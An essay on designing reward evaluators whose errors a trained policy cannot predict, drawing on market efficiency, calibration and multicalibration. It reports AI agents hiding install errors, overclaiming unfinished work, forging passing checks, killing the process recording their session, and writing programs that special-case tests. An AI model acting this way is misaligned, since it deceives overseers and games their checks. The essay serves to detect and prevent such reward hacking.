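The full argument applies most directly to people whose pay depends on finding scoring errors. If trainers offer a bounty for each error and the scores are nearly right, searchers will seldom earn anything and may stop looking, and new errors could then build up unnoticed. Paying searchers a fixed wage would avoid this.

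### Predictors with limited computation

An expectation given past prices is the estimate of someone who has extracted every pattern those prices contain. No real trader can do that, just as no policy can work out everything its information implies. The evaluator has the same limit, as the one-way function in the previous section showed.

Hasanhodzic and colleagues therefore define a market as efficient with respect to some resources, such as time or memory, if no strategy that uses only those resources can make a profit. In their model, the daily price changes follow a repeating pattern, and a strategy with memory m uses only the last m changes to predict whether the next will be up or down. If the pattern is −1, 1, −1, 1, −1, 1, 2, the best prediction for a strategy with memory 2 after −1 and then 1 is "down", which is right two times out of three.

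For every m, some market is provably efficient for strategies with memory m and inefficient for those with memory m + 1. In the simplest example, the price follows a repeating three-day pattern. It moves up or down by 1 at random on each of the first two days, and on the third it moves by the product of those two changes. Someone who remembers only the previous day's change can't predict the next one better than chance, but someone who remembers the last two can predict every third change with certainty.

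Score errors can have the same structure. Suppose an evaluator scores an answer 0.2 too high if it has both bullet points and a confident tone, or neither, and 0.2 too low if it has exactly one of them. If all four combinations are equally common, an observer who checks either feature alone finds an average error of zero. But a policy whose parameters can adjust the two features together can reliably gain 0.2.

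In this model, a strategy's trades also change the market. A correct guess moves that day's price change closer to zero and a wrong one moves it further away, so a simple strategy can make a market less efficient for others. Hasanhodzic and colleagues construct a market in which a high-memory strategy gains 2 per repetition of the pattern when it trades first. It gains 4 if a low-memory strategy has traded before it, but still only 2 if another high-memory strategy has.

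A crude correction of an evaluator can do similar damage. Suppose half of all long answers contain padding. The evaluator scores those 0.2 too high and scores other long answers correctly. Trainers who look only at length find that long answers score 0.1 too high on average, so they subtract 0.1 from all of them. The scores are now unbiased relative to an observer who sees only length. But the policy can distinguish padded answers from unpadded ones, and it still gains 0.2 by padding a long answer. Long answers without padding, which used to score correctly, now score 0.1 too low.

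Two papers on the difficulty of analysing prices appear to reach opposite conclusions. *Markets are efficient if and only if P = NP* (2010) links market efficiency to whether computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. If they can't, searching past prices for profitable strategies is too slow, and some patterns will survive. *Pragmatic Information, Computation, and the Efficient Market Hypothesis* (2026) gives a proof that predicting whether a market will reach a particular state is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory. It concludes that markets are efficient in practice because traders cannot do the computation.

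The disagreement largely disappears once we specify whose computational abilities we mean. If a market has a pattern that no trader can find, it is efficient relative to the traders but inefficient relative to a reasoner with unlimited computation. For a model in training, the useful sense is efficiency relative to the model itself, but its abilities grow, so it may later find patterns that were too complicated for it early in training.

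### Logical induction

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a market to define good reasoning about mathematical facts that a reasoner has not had time to work out. Each mathematical statement has a share that pays $1 if the statement is true, and the share's price is the reasoner's probability for the statement. The traders are computer programs whose running time on day n may grow no faster than some fixed power of n.

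A trader *exploits* the market if its possible losses have a limit and its possible gains do not. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. Once somebody proves the statement, the trader gains 50 cents a day without end. A *logical inductor* is a reasoner whose prices no efficient trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this criterion.

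One consequence is close to the condition on scores. Let Pᵢ be the price of the i-th statement on day i, and let Tᵢ be 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 picks out the cases to check. The reasoner's bias on those cases is

Σ wᵢ(Pᵢ − Tᵢ) / Σ wᵢ.

This tends to zero for any efficient way of choosing the weights, including ways that depend on the prices, if the total weight grows without limit and the reasoner gets good feedback. Good feedback means that an efficient program can find out how the earlier selected cases turned out before the reasoner prices the next one. The price corresponds to the score, the weights to a test function, and the feedback to an audit, which is a resource-intensive check that establishes an answer's true value.

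The prices can still be wrong about every statement. For example, the very distant digits of π are fixed, but if no efficient program can predict them, a logical inductor learns to assign a price, or probability, of about 0.1 to the claim that a particular one is a 7. Each such price is off by about 0.1 or 0.9, and no efficient trader can tell which.

Garrabrant and colleagues also show how such a reasoner can look biased when it is not. In their example, statements come in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on. The statements in each group are either all true or all false, and nobody can efficiently predict which. A probability of 50% is right for each statement, but just after a very large group of true statements, nearly all of the reasoner's 50% predictions so far will have come true. Audits of scores could mislead in the same way if many answers share one unpredictable cause.

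The guarantee is of limited practical use. It holds only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is, and Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "ultimately impractical". The criterion also allows a trader to win any finite amount before the prices adapt, and a policy needs only a finite number of updates to learn bad behavior. A frozen reward model also cannot keep learning from new proofs, as a logical inductor does.

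### The principle of unpredictable errors

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded, looked for a similar condition that doesn't involve a market. It studies *heuristic estimators*, hypothetical programs that estimate a mathematical quantity from whatever arguments they are given. G(Y | Π) is the estimate of a quantity Y given a set of arguments Π.

For example, let Y be the sum of the sixth decimal digits of the square roots of the 20 whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before any calculation, the natural guess for each digit is 4.5, the average of 0 to 9, so the estimate of Y is 90. If an argument shows that the digit for √101 is 5, the estimate should rise to 90.5. If another argument then shows that the digit for √102 is 4, the estimate should return to 90.

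ARC's *principle of unpredictable errors* is that an estimator should not be able to predict the direction of its own errors. ARC's first attempt to make this precise is a property called iterated estimation:

G( G(Y | Π) | Π′ ) = G(Y | Π′) whenever Π′ is part of Π.

When the estimator has only the first digit, its estimate is 90.5. It must also predict 90.5 for the estimate it will give once it has the second digit. This requirement is the law of iterated expectations with G in place of the average. A related property, error orthogonality, requires the estimator to predict zero correlation between its errors and any estimate based on arguments it has already taken into account.

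ARC found two drawbacks to the formula. An estimator could satisfy it "by fiat", by recognising a question about its own later estimate and repeating its current one. The formula also constrains only what the estimator concludes about its own output, so it provides little guidance on how to estimate anything else. The first drawback also matters for evaluators, because a language-model judge that predicts no bias in its own scores may have learned to give that answer whether or not they are biased.

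ARC then replaced the outer estimate with a real average over some distribution of problems. An estimator f is *accurate* with respect to a quantity X if

E[(Y − f(Y)) X] = 0,

so that its errors are uncorrelated with X. Suppose Y = 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1, and the estimator uses only the second part, 3c₂. Its average error is zero, and its errors are uncorrelated with its own estimates. But the average of the error times c₁ is 2, so anyone who can see c₁ can predict which way the estimate will be wrong.

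*Multiaccuracy* requires this for every X in a chosen set. Linear regression on the quantities in the set achieves it, but the regression coefficients can be hard to compute. ARC studied a sum with an enormous number of terms and two partial sums, each easy to compute. It proved that a general method for finding the right coefficients would also solve 3SAT, a standard problem with no known fast method. Approximating the coefficients by simple sampling can take exponentially many samples, and ARC does not know whether a better approach exists.

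A second problem was to estimate the permanent, a quantity calculated from a table of numbers. The permanent cannot be negative if every number in the table is positive or zero, but regression could still give a negative estimate. A more sensible way of combining the same information failed the accuracy condition. ARC therefore rejected accuracy as a statement of its principle and left open what the right statement is.

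These objections are less serious for someone training a model. ARC wants a rule for estimating any mathematical quantity, including those whose true value would take too much computation to find even once. Trainers care about one distribution of prompts and can usually establish the true value of some answers, so they can estimate the regression from data. They still have to decide which quantities to put in the set. If they leave out a quantity that the policy can use, their test will miss it, just as checking only the average error misses c₁.

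## Find what the policy can know that the evaluator does not

To choose those quantities, trainers have to identify what the policy can know that the evaluator does not. The policy may have seen events the evaluator did not, or worked out facts the evaluator cannot work out. It may also control qualities of an answer that the evaluator never measures.

### Unseen events

An AI agent reads web pages, runs commands and edits files, while its evaluator sees only a log or a final report. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models this situation mathematically. In the model, the policy sees everything, while the evaluator sees only some observations and forms a belief, which is a probability for each course of events that could have produced them. The score is the average true value of those courses of events, weighted by their probabilities, so two runs that leave the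 same log always get the same score.

In the paper's main example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a software package that needs the driver. The driver is worth 1 point. Installing CUDA adds 10 points if it works and subtracts 5 if it fails. The agent can also suppress error messages, in which case a failure leaves no trace in the log. The user dislikes hidden failures, so a hidden failure subtracts 1 point more than a visible one.

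If the driver appears in the log but CUDA does not, the agent either stopped after installing the driver or tried to install CUDA, failed and hid the error. The evaluator's *suspicion* is the probability it assigns to a hidden failure. The table shows two cases. In case 1, CUDA installs successfully 50% of the time and the evaluator's suspicion is 50%. In case 2, the figures are 10% and 90%.

| After installing the driver, the agent | True value, case 1 | Score, case 1 | True value, case 2 | Score, case 2 |
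|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

In case 1, the agent should try CUDA and log any error, but hiding errors scores a point higher. Hiding still scores higher at any suspicion below five in six. In case 2, CUDA will probably fail, so the agent should stop. But stopping looks like a hidden failure, and the agent scores higher by making a visible attempt. When Lang and colleagues trained policies in simulations of both cases, the policies learned the highest-scoring behaviour each time.

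In case 2, the trained policy's score is correct, since its behaviour is worth −2.5 and scores −2.5. The score for stopping is wrong, and the policy avoids stopping. Making the evaluator more or less suspicious would not help either. Hiding errors always scores higher than stopping, because at worst it leaves the same log and at best it leaves one that shows a successful installation.

Lang and colleagues call the behaviour in case 1 *deceptive inflation* and the behaviour in case 2 *overjustification*. The definitions split the score error into two parts. The overestimation is the amount by which the score exceeds the true value, or zero if it does not, and the underestimation is the same in the other direction. Both definitions compare a policy with the truly best one:

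- A policy shows deceptive inflation if its average overestimation and its average score are both higher than the best policy's.
- A policy shows overjustification if its average underestimation and its average true value are both lower than the best policy's.

They proved that if the highest-scoring policy is not truly the best, it must show at least one of the two, provided that the same events always produce the same observations. The proof is short. As shown earlier, the loss from seeking the score is at most the difference between two expected errors. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, restate the theorem in this form. If the policy that seeks the score loses anything, its average error must be higher than the best policy's. Since the error is the overestimation minus the underestimation,

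(increase in overestimation) + (decrease in underestimation) > 0,

and at least one of the two terms must be positive.

Neither definition mentions the policy's intentions. Emmons, one of the researchers, compares the two behaviours to those of a child told to clean the house by his parents in Filan's interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*. The child can sweep the dirt under the couch, or keep carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents see him working. A policy can learn either behaviour by trial and error, without any model of the evaluator's mind. Filan points out that overjustification has a good side, since people who worry about what an AI system is doing may be willing to give something up to stay informed.

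*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) finds that current agents commonly oversell incomplete work, and gives two possible explanations. Evaluators may have rewarded convincing summaries of work that the agents had not done. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that the agents always did what they reported, in which case the scores, even if all correct, never distinguished doing the work from claiming to have done it.

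*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) describes agents that faked success, for example by forging a passing check. This was most common in open-ended scientific tasks, which had no automatic check to expose it. In another run, an agent killed the process recording its session, and the task still counted as solved. These examples come from finished models, so they do not show that partial observation during training caused the behaviour.

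### Modelling what the evaluator believed

Lang and colleagues show that an ideal evaluator's scores would be right on average if it knew exactly how the policy behaves, even if it saw nothing. It would know how often the policy hides errors and would lower its scores for logs that show no errors. But training compares individual answers, and two runs with the same log would still get the same score, as the worked-out and guessed answers did in the first section.

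Trainers could instead try to work out what the evaluator believed and correct for it. In an early experiment, people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that had to grasp a ball. They sometimes gave good marks when the hand was only in front of the ball. If the trainers know that a person thought the hand was holding the ball, they can treat the good mark as approval of holding the ball.

Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, turn this into a general method. They describe each run by a list of features, such as whether the hand holds the ball, and give each feature a weight for how much the evaluator likes it. Then

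true value = sum of (weight × actual amount of the feature)

score = sum of (weight × amount the evaluator believes is there).

If the trainers know the scores and the believed amounts, they can try to solve the second equation for the weights and use them in the first equation. For example, if a person gives 1 point when they believe the hand is holding the ball and 0 otherwise, the trainers can infer a weight of 1. A run in which the hand only seems to hold the ball then gets its true value, 0.

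This works without other knowledge of the weights only if the evaluator notices every kind of problem at least sometimes. If evaluators never suspect a hidden error, their scores contain no information about how much they would mind one. Even a suspicious evaluator's scores can lack some of the information needed. Lang and colleagues tried a similar correction in four small simulations, including both cases in the table. It led to the best policy in three of them, though they attributed one of those results to luck. It failed in case 1 because a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no amount of feedback could show whether the evaluator valued the two kinds of success equally.

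The method also needs a list of features and what the evaluator believes about each. Li and colleagues object that people have to specify these beliefs by hand, which does not extend to open-ended tasks. Lang and Forré suggest taking the features from the internal representations of a large AI model. Trainers could imitate the evaluator's beliefs by showing the model only what the evaluator saw, asking it to think like a typical evaluator, or using an earlier, less capable version of it. Lang and Forré present these ideas as preliminary and have not tested them.

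### Facts found by thinking

An evaluator that sees everything the policy sees may still not know what the policy has worked out. In an example from jessicat, the trainers want the policy to give a partial solution to a Sudoku puzzle that somebody could complete. The policy solves the whole puzzle and gives only part of its solution, so it may know the rest when the evaluator does not.

An incomplete Sudoku grid can break no rules and still have no solution. In a Sudoku with the numbers 1 to 4, suppose the top row starts with 1 and 2, and the third cell of the second row is a 3. No row, column or box repeats a number. But the top row still needs a 3, and both of its empty cells are in a box that already has one. In a much larger puzzle, it may take a very long search to find a contradiction like this.

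The evaluator may be better at Sudoku than the policy and still be unable to tell whether the policy's partial solution is a dead end. If the puzzle has many solutions, the evaluator can find some, but most will not match the policy's numbers. If half of the partial solutions that look like this one are dead ends, the best score the evaluator can give is 0.5, and the policy gains nothing by solving the puzzle first.

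Christiano's oracle model shows why more computing power may not give the evaluator everything the policy knows. The policy and the evaluator can both query an oracle, a black box that answers one question at a time. Suppose the intended way of finding a good answer takes 1,000 queries. The policy can also cheat by looking up one of a million entries at random and using it to build a worthless answer that looks just as good. To catch this, the evaluator has to look up the same entry. With 10,000 queries, ten times as many as the honest search needs, it catches only 1% of cheats. Plagiarism is hard to detect for the same reason.

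The gap can be far larger with a one-way function, as in jessicat's earlier example. Suppose the function is SHA-256, which turns any input into a string of 256 bits, and a string is valuable if it is the output for some input that begins with 111. The policy can quickly make a valuable string by applying SHA-256 to an input that begins with 111, but an evaluator that sees only the string cannot tell it from a random one.

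In a second version, a string is valuable if no short input that begins with 111 produces it. The intended method is to pick a string at random. To confirm that the policy did this, the evaluator would have to try every short input. If 80 bits of the input can vary, this would take nearly 40 million years at a billion inputs per second.

Only the first version has an easy remedy. The evaluator can ask the policy for the input, check the string with one calculation, and give no points to a string without an input. Asking doesn't help in the second version, because an honest policy has no input to show and a dishonest one has no reason to reveal the input it used.

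| What the trainers want | Short proof that the answer is good | Short proof that the answer is bad |
|---|---|---|
| A partial Sudoku that somebody could complete | The completed grid | Usually none |
| A string made from an input that begins with 111 | The input | None |
| A string not made from such an input | None | The input |
| A program without security holes | Usually none | A working attack |
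| An original story | None | The source it copies |

A commenter on jessicat's page expects realistic tasks to involve many arguments on both sides, which leaves the problem of getting the policy to reveal the negative ones. Rewarding it for information about its own answer can backfire, because the policy may choose an answer that gives it a lot to reveal.

A policy that leaves a security hole by accident has no private knowledge of it. Its training can still go wrong if some ways of writing programs leave more holes than others and the evaluator detects none of them. If the riskier way is quicker or passes more tests, the updates will make it more common, even if the policy has no information about the risk.

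### Qualities the evaluator never measures

In *Can Coding Agents Be General Agents?* (2026), business software returned an error when an agent sent badly formatted data, but usually gave no warning when the agent made a poor decision or broke company policy. In one case, the agent invented a rule that damaged circuit boards belong in the fridge and wrote working code based on it. The agent almost always reported success, whether or not its solution was right. *Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) points out that agents can exploit gaps in a specification without deception or intent to evade evaluation.

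In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) argue that this is unavoidable. They build on 1991 work by the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, who showed that people with several tasks shift effort towards the ones that are easy to measure. A teacher whose pay depends on exam results, for instance, has a reason to spend less time on anything the exam leaves out.

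In Wang and Huang's model, an answer has many qualities, of which the evaluator measures only some. The policy divides a fixed amount of effort among them, with diminishing returns. Each quality has a weight w in the true value, and each measured quality also has a weight r in the score. The number λ, between 0 and 1, is how far the policy's behaviour follows the score instead of the true value. The policy then acts as if the weights were

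λr + (1 − λ)w for a measured quality, and

(1 − λ)w for an unmeasured one.

An unmeasured quality therefore loses a share λ of its weight, and every measured quality loses a smaller share, so effort moves from unmeasured qualities to measured ones. Suppose a report should be accurate and clear, but the evaluator measures only accuracy. The two qualities matter equally, each is worth the square root of the effort spent on it, and the policy has 100 units of effort.

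| λ | Effort on accuracy | Effort on clarity | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 14.14 |
| 0.1 | 55 | 45 | 14.12 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 13.42 |
| 0.9 | 99 | 1 | 10.95 |

Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking is a structural feature of finite evaluation and that developers cannot fix it like an ordinary bug. But much of this conclusion follows directly from the assumptions. If some qualities have no weight in the score, and the policy's behaviour depends on the score even slightly, some effort has to shift from those qualities to the scored ones. The theorem does not show that the effect is large. At λ = 0.1, the report loses about 0.1% of its value, and at λ = 0.9 it loses 23%.

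Trainers can also partly control the size of the effect. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the influence of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as trainers weaken the penalty for drifting from the original model. Wang and Huang note that the distortion shrinks when the same effort improves both measured and unmeasured qualities, as careful reasoning might improve accuracy and coherence.

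Wang and Huang's most doubtful claim is about evaluators that judge an answer as a whole. They argue that a single score measures only one dimension, however sophisticated the evaluator, and so leaves all the others uncontrolled. But the true value in their model is also a single number, the weighted sum of all the qualities. An evaluator that reported this number would weight every quality correctly and cause no distortion. The number of scores an evaluator reports doesn't determine which qualities affect them, which is what matters.

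An evaluator does not even have to measure every quality of every answer. Suppose it can check either the accuracy or the clarity of a report, but not both. After the policy has written the report, the evaluator tosses a coin, checks one of the two and doubles the result. The expected score is

½ × 2 × accuracy + ½ × 2 × clarity = accuracy + clarity,

which is the true value. Each check covers only half of the qualities, but the policy cannot predict which half, so it has no reason to neglect either. Wang and Huang's theorem does not cover this case because it assumes that the same qualities always go unmeasured. The argument still applies to qualities that the trainers have not thought of or cannot check at any acceptable price.

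Wang and Huang also argue that the problem gets worse as agents receive more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in a new way. If every tool and every pair adds one quality to check, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. With five checks per tool, trainers would cover 91% of the qualities for 10 tools and 10% for 100. This growth is a good reason to expect more gaps in complex tasks, but the calculation gives every interaction equal weight, although many may hardly matter. A test of the final result can also catch a bad interaction that nobody listed.

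### A checklist for a planned training task

1. List what the policy will see and do during the task, and mark what reaches the evaluator. Look for two runs that would leave the same record but differ in true value. Include runs that the policy does not currently produce, and good behaviour that could look bad.

2. Find the cheapest way to make something that looks like a good answer. Compare its cost with the cost of the honest method and the cost of catching it.

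3. For each thing the trainers want, ask whether the policy could prove that its answer has it. If so, require the proof. If only a flaw has a short proof, do not count the absence of a reported flaw as evidence that the answer is good.

4. List the qualities that matter and how much each is worth. Change one at a time in some sample answers and see how far the score moves, as Wang and Huang recommend. A quality that does not move the score will probably get too little effort, and one that moves it too far will get too much.

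5. Include some tasks that the policy cannot finish. Otherwise, the scores may never distinguish finishing a task from claiming to have finished it.

6. Run the evaluator on answers already known to be right or wrong. In SWE-Gym, a collection of programming tasks for training agents, *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) found that 55% of the tasks it judged had a test that rejected correct solutions. Models trained on the audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two separate benchmarks than models trained on the original ones. Filtering the original tasks by how often models passed them brought no such gain.

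## Turn the condition into a statistical test

True values are hard to establish, but assume for now that trainers know them for a random sample of the policy's answers. They can then compute each answer's score error. If the condition holds, nothing the policy knows should help predict these errors, so trainers can test the condition by trying to predict them. Economists have long checked forecasts in a similar way.

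### Regressing outcomes on forecasts

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, examined forecasts of the American economy by banks, large companies and financial magazines. They fitted a straight line that predicts each outcome from its forecast. If we treat the score as a forecast of the true value, the line is

U = α + βB + v,

where v is the part of the true value that the line leaves unexplained. The forecasts pass if α = 0 and β = 1, because the line's best guess is then the forecast itself. If β is below 1, high forecasts tend to be too high compared with low ones.

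The average squared error has three parts:

E[(B − U)²] = (average error)² + (1 − β)² · variance of B + variance of v.

Adding a constant to every forecast can remove the average error, and shrinking or stretching the forecasts can bring the slope to 1. The variance of v remains, so forecasts can pass the test and still be inaccurate.

Most of the forecasts for 1953 to 1963 failed the test, mainly because they were too low on average. One set of forecasts for gross national product averaged $447 billion, while the actual average was $458 billion. For spending on plant and equipment, the slope was about 0.6, so when one forecast was $10 billion higher than another, actual spending was only about $6 billion higher on average.

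The average error can be zero even when the slope is not 1. Suppose the fitted line is U = 0.35 + 0.5B and the average score is 0.7. The average true value is also 0.7, but answers that score 0.9 are worth only 0.8 on average, and answers that score 0.5 are worth 0.6. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025), which applies these tests to a central bank, cites the argument that α = 0 and β = 1 together guarantee an average error of zero.

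A policy cannot always exploit a score that fails the slope test. The showy answers in the earlier example, which scored 1.3 or −0.7 at random, would make the slope far less than 1. But a policy that cannot predict their scores gains nothing by writing them. The slope matters when developers choose among finished answers by score, or when the policy has learned to predict a fixed evaluator's scores.

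### Adding what the policy knows

Mincer and Zarnowitz mention a stricter standard from the economist John Muth, under which a "rational" forecast also uses all available information. To test for this, economists add a variable z that was known when the forecast was made:

U = α + βB + γz + v.

If the forecast fully uses z, γ should be zero. *Testing Quantile Forecast Optimality* (2023) checked a version of this test on simulated data. The weight on z was zero when the outcomes did not depend on z, and differed from zero when the outcomes depended on z but the forecasts did not use it.

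For a policy that chooses an answer before seeing the score, trainers can leave the score out of the regression and predict the error directly:

B − U = a + cz + v.

Here a and c should both be zero. The variable z could be the answer's length, the number of sources the policy looked up, or whether the policy worked out the answer or guessed.

The test must group answers by something the policy could know when it chose them. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues (2017), in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses*, explain why with two cities. For ten days, a forecaster gives a daily chance of rain of 80% in city A and 20% in city B, and it then rains on eight days in A and two in B. These are excellent forecasts, but the mayor of A might complain that the forecaster was much more pessimistic about A's sunny days than about B's. The mayor is sorting the days by whether they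 turned out sunny, which nobody knew in advance.

Trainers would make the same mistake if they sorted answers by true value. Among answers that score 0.7, the scores of the right ones always look 0.3 too low and those of the wrong ones 0.7 too high, even if 0.7 is the best possible score given what the policy knows.

### Calibration

A straight line can miss errors that curve. If the middle scores are too high and both the highest and lowest are too low, the fitted line may still have α = 0 and β = 1. Calibration removes this restriction by requiring the scores to be right at every level:

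E[U | B] = B.

Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) gives the usual illustration. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and similarly for every other forecast.

We can also write this with test functions. Scores are calibrated if, for every function h of the score,

E[h(B)(B − U)] = 0.

The usual measure of failure is the *expected calibration error*, the average size of the gap between the score and E[U | B]. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) shows that this error equals the largest value of E[h(B)(U − B)] over all functions h with values between −1 and 1. The best h is 1 where scores are too low and −1 where they are too high. Choosing h is like being a trader in an efficient market who may use only the current price to decide whether to buy or sell.

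Expected calibration error can change abruptly when the scores barely change. Suppose an evaluator scores every answer 0.5, and half are right. The error is zero. If the evaluator now gives the right answers 0.501 and the wrong ones 0.499, the error jumps to about 0.5, although the scores have become more informative. Gopalan and Hu therefore recommend limiting the test functions, for example to ones that change only gradually with the score.

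Calibration is also a weak requirement. As Dawid notes, a forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every day is perfectly calibrated. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and on 80% of days that follow a rainy one. A forecaster who assumes days are independent will settle on 50% and pass the calibration test. But on days after rain, the forecasts are 30 percentage points too low.

Dawid proved that a forecaster who follows the laws of probability, and learns each outcome before making the next forecast, must expect to pass every test of this kind in the long run. The tester may choose the days by any rule that uses only information the forecaster already had. Dawid found this troubling because such forecasters must be certain of their own calibration, however badly they have done so far. An evaluator's confidence in its own scores is therefore poor evidence that they are calibrated.

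### Multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues were concerned about unfair predictions. A lender might give everyone in a poor neighbourhood the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability matches the neighbourhood's average repayment rate, the predictions are calibrated there, but they are too low for residents who could easily repay. Their remedy is to require accuracy within many overlapping groups.

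For a group S, they require the average error in S to be at most some small number α. When this holds for every group in a chosen collection, it is a form of the multiaccuracy that ARC studied:

|E[B − U | S]| ≤ α for every S in the collection.

*Multicalibration* requires the scores to be calibrated within every group. In its exact form,

E[U | B, S] = B for every S in the collection.

The definition by Hébert-Johnson and colleagues allows errors of up to α, and allows larger errors for a fraction α of each group, because some combinations of group and score contain very few cases.

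More recent work often replaces groups with test functions. *Calibrated Multiaccuracy* (Lu, Noarov and Roth, 2026) defines the multiaccuracy error as the largest magnitude of E[g(z)(U − B)] over a class of functions g, where z is a list of features of each case. A group corresponds to a function that is 1 inside the group and 0 outside.

Each of these properties, and each version of the condition on scores, then requires the error times a test function to average to zero. They differ only in the class of test functions.

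| Property | What the test functions can depend on |
|---|---|
| Zero average error | Nothing |
| Calibration | The score |
| Multiaccuracy | Chosen features of the case |
| Multicalibration | The score and chosen features |
| Correct expected update | Each parameter's effect on the probability of the answer |
| Unbiased relative to the policy | The policy's information and the answer |
| Calibrated given the policy's information | The score, the policy's information and the answer |

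As with Fama's trading rules, a score that is unbiased relative to the policy passes the test for every function of I and y. A score that passes for every function is also unbiased, because one of those functions is 1 where the expected error given I and y is positive and −1 where it is negative. The average product of this function and the error is the average size of the expected error, which is zero only if the expected error is zero in every case that occurs. Trainers cannot try every function of everything the policy knows, so they choose a smaller class.

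The average product over all answers can be small even when the error within a small group is large. If 1% of answers score 0.6 too high, the average product is only 0.006, which might pass as negligible. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues instead measure the error within each group, which here would be 0.6. Trainers should do the same, because a policy can make a rare kind of answer common.

Two recent papers apply these definitions to language models. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* (2026) treats the known biases of language-model judges as failures of multicalibration. The judge sees a prompt and two anonymous responses and estimates the probability that people would prefer one over the other. For each group of cases, the test divides the judge's estimates into bands and compares each band with people's actual preferences. *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language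 Models* (2026) also gives the predictor the model's written reasoning. Groups could then depend on what the policy wrote before answering, which is closer to the policy's own information than the final answer alone.

### Answers that special-case the tests

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 programs and the evaluator gives each a score of 0.7. Audits find that 700 are right. The average error is zero, and the scores are perfectly calibrated.

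However, 200 of the programs special-case the tests by recognising the test inputs and returning the expected results without solving the general problem. Only 20 of these are right, because they happen to handle the other inputs too.

| Programs | Number | Right | Average true value | Average score error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Special-case the tests | 200 | 20 | 0.10 | +0.60 |
| All others | 800 | 680 | 0.85 | −0.15 |
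| Total | 1,000 | 700 | 0.70 | 0 |

If z is 1 for programs that special-case the tests and 0 for the rest, the fitted line is U = 0.85 − 0.75z. The weight of −0.75 is about 30 times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The scores therefore fail both multiaccuracy and multicalibration for any collection of groups that includes the programs that special-case the tests.

The policy can get worse without losing any score, as in the earlier example of guessed answers. If it special-cases every program, its average true value falls to 0.1.

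### Outcome indistinguishability

*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes these properties as a guessing game. A program is given an answer and a result, "right" or "wrong", which is either real or simulated by drawing "right" with probability equal to the score. The scores pass if no program in a chosen class can tell real results from simulated ones. This is essentially multiaccuracy when the program is not given the score, and essentially multicalibration when it is. Stricter versions let the program request scores for other answers or read the evaluator's code. A policy in training also gets scores for many answers of its own choosing, so a test on a fixed sample may be too weak. But the paper proves that, under standard assumptions about which problems are hard, in some cases no efficient predictor can pass the stricter versions, even if all the tests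 are efficient.

### Predicting the evaluator's loss

So far, trainers have had to list the groups to check. *When does a predictor know its own loss?* (Gollakota, Gopalan and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to search for them by training a second model to predict how inaccurate each score will be and comparing its predictions with the evaluator's own implied estimates.

Suppose the true value is 0 or 1 and the score is meant as the probability of 1. The loss is the squared error, (B − U)². If the score is correct as a probability, the expected loss is

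B(1 − B).

For a score of 0.7, this estimate is 0.21. Gollakota and colleagues call it the *self-entropy predictor*. A *loss predictor* is any other estimate of the loss, and its *advantage* is how much lower its average squared error is than the self-entropy predictor's.

In the example of the 1,000 programs, the average loss is 0.45 for programs that special-case the tests and 0.15 for the others. The overall average is 0.21, as the scores imply. A loss predictor that detects special-casing can predict 0.45 for the first group and 0.15 for the second, which gives it an advantage of 0.0144.

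Their main result is that such an advantage is possible only if multicalibration fails. It follows from a short identity. For a true value of 0 or 1,

(B − U)² − B(1 − B) = (2B − 1)(B − U).

The left side is the loss minus the evaluator's own estimate. The right side is the score error multiplied by a number that depends only on the score. So anyone who can predict when the loss will exceed the estimate can predict the score error.

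To make this exact, write s for the left side and δ for the difference between the loss predictor's estimate and the evaluator's. Then

advantage = E[s²] − E[(s − δ)²] = 2E[δs] − E[δ²].

If the advantage is A, then E[δs] is at least A/2. Using the identity,

E[δ(2B − 1)(B − U)] ≥ A/2.

So the score error is correlated with δ(2B − 1), which depends only on the score and what the loss predictor sees. That function is a *witness*, a test function that shows multicalibration has failed. In the example, the correlation is 0.0144, twice the guaranteed minimum.

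Conversely, suppose some function δ with values between −1 and 1 has E[δs] = b > 0. Adding bδ to the evaluator's own estimate gives a loss predictor with an advantage of 2b² − b²E[δ²], which is at least b². Finding a useful loss predictor is therefore about as hard as finding this kind of failure in the scores.

What a loss predictor can detect depends on its inputs. Gollakota and colleagues distinguish several levels of input, which the table applies to a reward model.

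| The loss predictor sees | Example for a reward model | An advantage shows that |
|---|---|---|
| Only the score | The score | The scores are not calibrated |
| The score and the evaluator's inputs | The prompt and answer | The evaluator misused information it had |
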